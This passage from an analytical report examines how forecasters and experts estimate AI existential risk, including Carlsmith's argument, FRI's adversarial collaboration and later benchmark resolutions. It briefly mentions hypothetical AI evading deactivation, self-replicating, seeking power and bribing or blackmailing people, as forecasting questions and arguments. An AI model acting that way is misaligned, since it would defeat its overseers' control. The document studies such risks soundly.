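He had anticipated the other problems too, and tried rewriting the argument with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. When he gave every premise a low probability and then a high one, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

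Guessing the probability of catastrophe in one go is no safer, because people may forget how many things have to go wrong first. Listing many alternative routes to an outcome biases the estimate upward, because small overestimates for each route add up.

The mismatch between 0.2% and 1% is poor evidence that the superforecasters committed the fallacy. The median answers to different premises come from different people, so their product need not match anyone's view. In the first round the mismatch was in the opposite direction, with the medians multiplying to about 0.9% and a median overall forecast of 0.3%.

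It is more useful to compare each person's overall forecast with the product of their own six figures. In the first round, the two roughly matched for most people. The two striking exceptions were both superforecasters with AI expertise. One gave figures that multiply to about 0.007% but put the overall probability at 5%. The other's figures multiply to 0.4%, but their overall forecast was 15%. They probably either set some steps too low or counted routes that the premises leave out. Carelessness is less likely, since the survey described the fallacy and asked reviewers to compare their product with a direct estimate.

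The six-step structure also can't explain why the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith, because he used the same steps. Another reviewer of the report multiplied his own figures for the six premises and got 30%.

### Why Carlsmith barely moved

Carlsmith read reviews by people with excellent forecasting records who thought his conclusion much too pessimistic. He moved only somewhat towards their view, because he found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and was unsure how much to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also said he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

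That last reason is respectable, but Carlsmith spelled out a drawback. If he would have raised his estimate had the superforecasters been more worried than expected, he must lower it at least somewhat when they are not. Otherwise he could expect his estimate to rise, on average, just from asking them.

The size of the required change depends on what Carlsmith expected. Suppose he starts at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will come out lower than he does, and would go up to 14% if they didn't. His possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 10%, so a low result should bring him down to 9%. If their agreement would have taken him to 30%, the same low result should bring him down to 5%. Carlsmith had made no explicit forecast of the outcome, but thought he would have expected lower numbers. A small update is therefore consistent, provided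 that their agreement would also have moved him only a little.

He gave reasons in the report to doubt his own view, noting that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it and that he had chosen to work on the problem himself. After the review, he named the expectations of financial markets and academic economists as reasons to be more sceptical.

He also suggested that much of the disagreement was about how to weigh considerations both sides already knew about. That kind of disagreement is harder to settle by argument, and he thought such weighing might be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, they could be right without being able to write down a reason that would convince him, and he would have little besides their track record to judge them by.

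### A lecture at Harvard

A general audience changed its views more readily. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions for another 13 minutes.

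*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The question set no deadline, so we can't tell from the answers when people expected such AI to arrive.

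The median rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people whose answers could be matched. Respondents had to choose one of seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A single forecaster making that change would multiply her odds by about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for a change from 50% to 70%. Fifty-four people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

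The change was largest among people who said they had known little about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what we would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again. The groups had also started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved further. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers held their opinions loosely and went along with any confident speaker. Their confidence in their answers rose more than anyone else's, which fits either explanation. The survey also asked about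 familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates.

The cause of the overall rise is less clear. The study had no comparison group that took both surveys but heard a lecture on something else, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from social pressure, or from guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. Anonymous polling reduces social pressure but doesn't remove it. The second survey came straight after the event, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the matched sample exaggerates the rise. Soares was also a co-author of the study.

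The audience was also not typical. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift. This means the pattern in the 35 changed answers was 3,734 times as likely if people went up with exactly the frequency observed as it was if they were equally likely to go up or down. The ratio is good evidence that the rise was more than random fluctuation, but it has no bearing on what caused the rise or whether Soares is right, so it is not a Bayes factor for the danger of AI.

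### A comparison with a control group

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did use a control. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short passage chosen at random from four, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings: computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of how hard AI is to control, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

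Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the warnings did no measurably better than the magazine article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. In earlier interviews by Vael Gates, which Field cites, machine learning researchers similarly preferred technical material written by people in their own field.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable. The reading took less than five minutes, and 77% of respondents had agreed beforehand that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

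Field also found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation for one central term was only −0.23, and people who are already worried may read more about AI safety. Many respondents could have been persuaded about timing, since 42% had agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. But when Field asked what was least plausible in the readings, some objected to forecasting from trends at all. One compared the reasoning to Kurzweil's, as sceptics in the 2022 tournament had done, and another said that anyone who could predict the future by extending a graph would be rich from the stock market.

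## Eight weeks of debate between sceptics and the concerned, 2023

In April and May 2023, FRI paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI to argue with each other for eight weeks. They could press each other to answer objections, which people reading an essay or hearing a lecture can rarely do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI wanted to find out whether the 2022 tournament had failed to persuade people because participants never properly heard the other side.

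### Who took part

In the tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI picked people who worked well with others and whose written reasoning had impressed its staff or other participants.

FRI expected the 11 concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first names. FRI then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the 11 had good public records on short-term forecasts.

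The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, even though it was the sceptics who had supposedly not taken in the arguments. The sceptics had extra reading, including Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. They also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

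Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started discussions and stepped in when people became combative.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. AI permanently ruling over billions of people would not count, although Carlsmith's argument was largely about humans losing power in that way.

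### What eight weeks changed

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. It isn't clear whether the sceptics' forecasts rose or fell overall, since their median rose while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

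Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited the way policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk since the recent release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, and one gave no reason. The debate is therefore a likely cause of at most three of the six changes. FRI had no comparison group of concerned researchers who did not take part, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds that spring without the debate.

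Changes of mind seem to be more common in adversarial collaborations between scientists. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But some of those scholars had new results from studies they had run together, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

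### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organise their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. The simplest is that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other.

In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave much the same lists. Both knew the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger had little evidence from real systems. They also knew the concerned group's arguments that AI was progressing quickly, that nobody knew how to give it the right goals, and that competition would make developers careless. Both groups could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

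Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though one sceptic and three of the concerned were not, and some complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. FRI calls this "moderate" evidence against a failure to engage in its summary, but "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers compared the lists themselves and a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Still, the typical sceptic had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on AI risk alone, so lack of attention is a much less plausible explanation for the result than it was after the tournament.

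### Measuring what would change a mind

The two groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. In that case, learning what happened by 2030 should narrow their disagreement.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend roughly an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should give if the event did not happen, using the rule that had limited Carlsmith's update, which is that possible later forecasts must average out to the present one.

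FRI used these numbers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her forecast of catastrophe. It measured improvement with the log score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The score is zero if she was certain and right, and falls further below zero the less probability she gave to that outcome.

Take FRI's example of a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25%. Using logarithms to base 10, she will score −0.602 if it happens and −0.125 if it doesn't. If her 25% is right, her expected score is:

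*0.25 × (−0.602) + 0.75 × (−0.125) = −0.2442*

Now suppose she has a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The same calculation gives an expected score of −0.1009 at 6.2% and −0.2642 at 29.7%. Before she knows the answer, her expected score is therefore:

*0.20 × (−0.1009) + 0.80 × (−0.2642) = −0.2315*

The value of information is 0.0127, the difference between −0.2315 and −0.2442. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen would raise her score to zero, a gain of 0.2442. The crux is therefore about 5% as valuable to her as the oracle.

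The general formula is:

*Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))*

*D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))*

Here C is the crux event and U is the catastrophe. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log score from forecasting *q* when the right probability is *p*.

FRI's example of a sceptic starts at 1%. His crux also has a 20% chance of happening, and it would move him to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. His expected gain from the crux is 0.0023. An oracle would give him only 0.0243, because he is already nearly certain of the answer, so the crux is worth about 9.5% of the oracle. FRI chose both examples to match its results. The median value of each person's most informative question was 5.29% of the oracle's among the concerned and 9.53% among the sceptics.

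None of the questions resolving by 2030 did as well across a whole group. The best one for the median sceptic, worth 1.15% of the oracle, was whether superforecasters would raise their forecast of extinction from AI to 5%. The best one for the median concerned participant, worth 2.43%, was whether prominent alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the goals its makers intend, would halve their own estimates of catastrophe. Whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070 was worth 8.93% to the median concerned participant but only 0.02% to the median sceptic. Of the questions resolving by 2030, each group was most interested in whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Those people would probably do so only after seeing important new evidence, so this interest need not be simple deference.

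Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Some participants pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s, and many did not see what growth had to do with catastrophe. An economic boom might still change someone's mind about when transformative AI will arrive, but FRI measured only the effect on forecasts of catastrophe.

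### Why the best shared crux would settle so little

A question can be informative to each of two people and still leave them as far apart as before, so FRI also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should reduce their disagreement. FRI measured their present disagreement by how much log score each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. It then calculated the disagreement if the crux happens and if it doesn't, averaged the two, and subtracted the result from the present disagreement. A negative value means the two people should expect to end up further apart.

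The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI asked a quick version and a detailed version of the question, and one or the other was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

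In the pair with the median value of discrimination, FRI calls the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

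To average the last two gaps, FRI needed one probability that evaluators would find the abilities. It took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 plus 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today's gap. The reduction is 5.35% when measured with log scores.

The answer could move Yael's forecast by several points, but the expected gap shrinks by only one. Neither Yael nor Blake can consistently expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so if they agreed on the chance that evaluators would find these abilities, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. Under the combined probability, which is therefore lower than hers, Yael is more likely to be reassured than she expects. Blake's forecast hardly moves either way.

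A strong crux needs two people who disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In FRI's example, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused transformative growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. Learning whether that growth happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

The two groups disagreed about how future events would affect the risk of catastrophe. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 alignment would have a theoretical solution accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower her forecast of catastrophe to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change his. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would raise his forecast from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant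 would stay at 25%.

That change would multiply the sceptic's odds by ten, so by his own standards the finding would be strong evidence. He would still need further evidence with a Bayes factor of about 33 to reach 25%. He also gave the finding only a 1% chance. Consistency partly explains why that chance is low, because someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to later believing it is at least 1% likely.

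FRI expected the question about alignment researchers to increase disagreement by about 10% for the median pair. The concerned gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and would be much relieved if they did. The sceptics gave it a 3% chance, and most of them wouldn't care. Combining the two forecasts gives a probability below 20%, so the concerned are more likely than they expect to be disappointed and become more worried.

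These figures are rough. With so few participants, many of the differences between questions could be due to chance. People's forecasts of what they would believe after an event are also unstable. One question imagined two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, so the same events had gone from greatly increasing their concern to slightly reducing it.

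People may also be poor at predicting their own changes of mind. The concerned often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of growing political attention to AI. FRI also did not ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once. The 5% is the change they predicted in 2023 from learning the answer to one question, and events may change their minds much more.

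### What would count as an answer

Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the questions to resolve in 2030. Earlier evidence can settle a question only if it meets the exact wording, and a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens.

The METR question requires evaluators to find that leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". Tests that closely simulate real conditions are enough, and the evaluators decide by their own standards what counts as effective. A model that broke out of a test environment would not settle the question by itself. The question doesn't specify how hard the model must be to switch off, and keeping spare copies on rented computers is much easier than taking over a guarded data centre.

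A related question with a lower bar is whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, costing at least $10 million, after it shows "at least one instance of 'power-seeking behavior'". A single act of hacking that no one told the system to do would be enough if the developer then tried to disable it. Stopping one group of agents while continuing to run the model might not count. A yes would move the median concerned participant's forecast to 30% and the median sceptic's to only 0.2%.

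Other questions depend on what particular people say. The one on superforecasters requires that the tournament's forecasters be surveyed again in 2030 and that their median forecast of the probability of extinction from AI be at least 5%. It would not count if they only predicted earlier dates for AGI. The one on alignment researchers requires three of five named people to say that their estimate of the probability of catastrophe has halved, but it does not record their starting estimates.

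### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about what follows

The third possible explanation is that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future. The results on this point are the most relevant to timing. FRI asked about "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

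FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

As in the tournament, then, the sceptics already accepted that very capable AI would probably come this century. The agreement about 2100 is weaker than it sounds, however, because one person could expect powerful AI in 2035 and another in 2085 while both gave it a 90% chance by 2100. Forecasts about particular events help to show where the groups differed:

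| Event | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI is responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| AI controlling a robot assembles a detailed model car by 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software by 2030, without being asked | 2% | 10% |
| World output exceeds its previous record by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

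The sceptics expected slightly more than the concerned from AI in programming and mathematics, but much less from robots and from AI acting without instructions. The two groups' forecasts on economic growth did not overlap, as the highest sceptic gave 11.2% and the lowest concerned participant gave 15%. The groups disagreed sharply about the arrival of TAI if it means very rapid growth, but much less if it means machines with great intellectual ability, at least over the century as a whole.

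FRI read the sceptics' explanations and held follow-up calls with three of them to find out what could explain the centuries between powerful AI and 2450. Some expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work. Others thought AI's physical skills would lag well behind its reasoning, or that it would run out of useful training data. Society might also decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely used by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned.

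The concerned replied that human-level AI would speed up research on better AI, so the remaining obstacles might not last long. They also argued that it would not necessarily need robots, since it could act through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people. These arguments are about how quickly ability turns into power, and a forecaster could accept every claim about improving models without accepting them.

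The groups were also closer over longer periods. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a halving of the human population, or average wellbeing below four out of ten. It gave these medians:

| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
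| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each median can come from a different person. The sceptics put a 30% chance on a bad outcome within a thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%, but expected most of the danger after 2100. This supports the idea that much of the dispute about risk is about timing. I would not put much weight on forecasts for the next thousand years, though, and many participants said they had little confidence in their own long-range numbers.

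Even if the participants had agreed about transformative growth, they would still have disagreed about catastrophe. If economic growth exceeded 15% by 2070, ten participants would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show how powerful and dangerous AI had become, while others thought an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control AI.

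### Which claim is extraordinary?

A final possible explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and so had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity, having survived for hundreds of thousands of years, was unlikely to die out within decades. The concerned pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, so it would be more surprising if people survived alongside something much smarter than themselves than if they died out.

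One concerned participant, whom FRI calls Teshi, noticed that the two groups did the same calculation in opposite directions. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, and got a small chance of extinction. The concerned did the same with everything that had to go right for humanity to survive, and got a small chance of survival. Both methods are open to the problems with multiplying many steps that were raised in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, and the result depends heavily on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default.

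The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought such arguments often fail in the real world, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in actual systems. An essay with a better theoretical argument may therefore do little to persuade a sceptic.

This explanation fits the participants' comments, but it is the least tested of the four. FRI inferred it from what they wrote, and did not measure their general trust in theory or check whether they would divide the same way on another subject. The organisers noticed that sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and suggested that personality might play a part, but 22 people are too few to show much. It is also easy to attribute to "worldview" whatever the other explanations don't account for.

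### The people FRI chose

FRI recruited people because they held opposing views, which limits how far the result generalises. The sceptics were fairly typical of superforecasters, with a starting median of 0.10%, compared with 0.38% for extinction among all the superforecasters in the tournament. But the concerned group's median of 25% was far above the 3% that AI experts had given for extinction there, even allowing for the slightly broader definition of catastrophe. Almost no participants held intermediate views, and such people might have been more willing to change their minds.

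The sceptics had also spent four months in the tournament with access to people who were worried about AI, and had still given forecasts below 1%. FRI was in effect trying again with people the arguments had already failed to persuade. Some of the concerned worked on AI safety, so lowering their forecasts a lot might have meant questioning their choice of career.

Recruiting this way made sense because explaining a large disagreement requires people who disagree, and FRI looked for participants who would discuss it constructively. The study gives good evidence that groups of informed people can listen to each other for weeks and still give medians that differ by a factor of more than 160. It gives much weaker evidence about how far argument would move an undecided forecaster. FRI also selected participants for their views on catastrophe, not timing, so the study did not test whether eight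 weeks of debate would change the mind of someone who doubts that powerful AI will arrive this century.

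## What happened when forecasts about AI came due

The sceptics in FRI's debates wanted evidence from real systems, and some of that evidence arrived sooner than most forecasters expected. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers, including several about what AI could do rather than what harm it might cause.

### Four results that few expected

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

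| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems, with no list of answers to choose from | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard at the annual contest for school students, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
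| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise of this size proves little, since a person who gives each of ten events a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen. But all four of these events happened. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a Bayes factor of about 65.

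The four results were far from independent, however, because better language models helped with all of them. If a single cause had decided all four, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The Bayes factor would then be less than 4, which is probably closer to the truth. The experts had a more accurate view of AI progress, but they too thought three of the four results unlikely.

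The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were further off on both questions. So the participants didn't underestimate progress in every technology. The AI questions were about what the best system could do on a test, while the climate questions were about prices and quantities from working plants. Forecasters may tend to underrate the first kind of progress and overrate the second, though two climate questions are too few to establish that.

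The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the rule that continued the current trend.

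This is only limited help with TAI, because forecasters disagree, as the tournament's teams had, about which trend to extend.

### The benchmark contests of 2021 to 2023

The tournament's participants already had a warning about AI benchmarks from an earlier contest. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

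Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best system had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a test of recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can classify pictures altered to fool it.

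The MATH record appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked much more accurate, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact size of the miss. But the timing also shows how quickly a forecast based on gradual improvement can fail when progress comes in jumps.

Steinhardt considered whether Hypermind's forecasters had just done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which hurt some of the forecasts. But he had also paid Samotsvety, the forecasting team with the strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH performance in 2026 without that limit. A system scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score above 50% by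 2025. He thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. When his group released MATH, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what machines could do.

A year later some forecasters did much better. Steinhardt had published his own distributions for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The MATH result was 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was 86.4% (also reported in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025), the 66th percentile of his forecast. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. So it was possible to predict the progress, although two successful forecasts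 are a short record.

Steinhardt also looked at the tournament's forecasts for 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55%. Around the time those forecasts were due, Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to about 50%. The superforecasters' final forecasts were much higher, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate future progress. Some of the change may be because forecasters ran out of time in the first stage. Even so, this looks like the kind of update that four months of argument about extinction had failed to produce, and it came after Minerva's result. The update was still too small, as the 9.3% in the table shows.

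### Whose long-range forecasts deserve trust?

FRI divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and compared the groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various long-range risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Others therefore can't settle the long-range questions by deferring to the forecasters who were most accurate on the short-range ones.

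Superforecasters had no overall lead over the experts on the questions that resolved. This weakens the argument that we should prefer their low estimates of extinction risk from AI because they are better at forecasting. The result doesn't give much support to the experts' higher estimates either. The experts forecast AI benchmarks better, but across the tournament, more accurate people were not consistently more worried.

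It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging long-range risk. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, and luck in the measure hides real correlations. If risk forecasts contain no such error, then:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill)*

If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and lower concern would appear as only 0.15. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction, so FRI could easily have missed the correlation. A strong link between measured accuracy and concern is much harder to reconcile with the data.

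Most of the resolved questions also had little to do with AI. Someone who forecasts the price of hydrogen well may have no special insight into AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another, and that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own fields.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Where the two sides gave similar short-range forecasts, the results could not help decide between their long-range views.

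A later survey found much the same about timing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Respondents also said when they expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected such machines after 2030 were very slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the later group was optimistic about AI by the standards of the 2022 tournament, since 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040. The comparison therefore didn't really include long-range sceptics.

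These records justify giving trained forecasters and experts more weight than untrained members of the public, and a group's median more weight than a typical member's opinion. For AI benchmarks over the next few years, it makes sense to listen most to people who follow the field closely and whose published forecasts have turned out well. But no group has a record that justifies accepting its date for TAI on trust.

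### A test score expected after 2030

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which FRI published in July 2025, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team on results from April 2025, only months after the participants made their forecasts.

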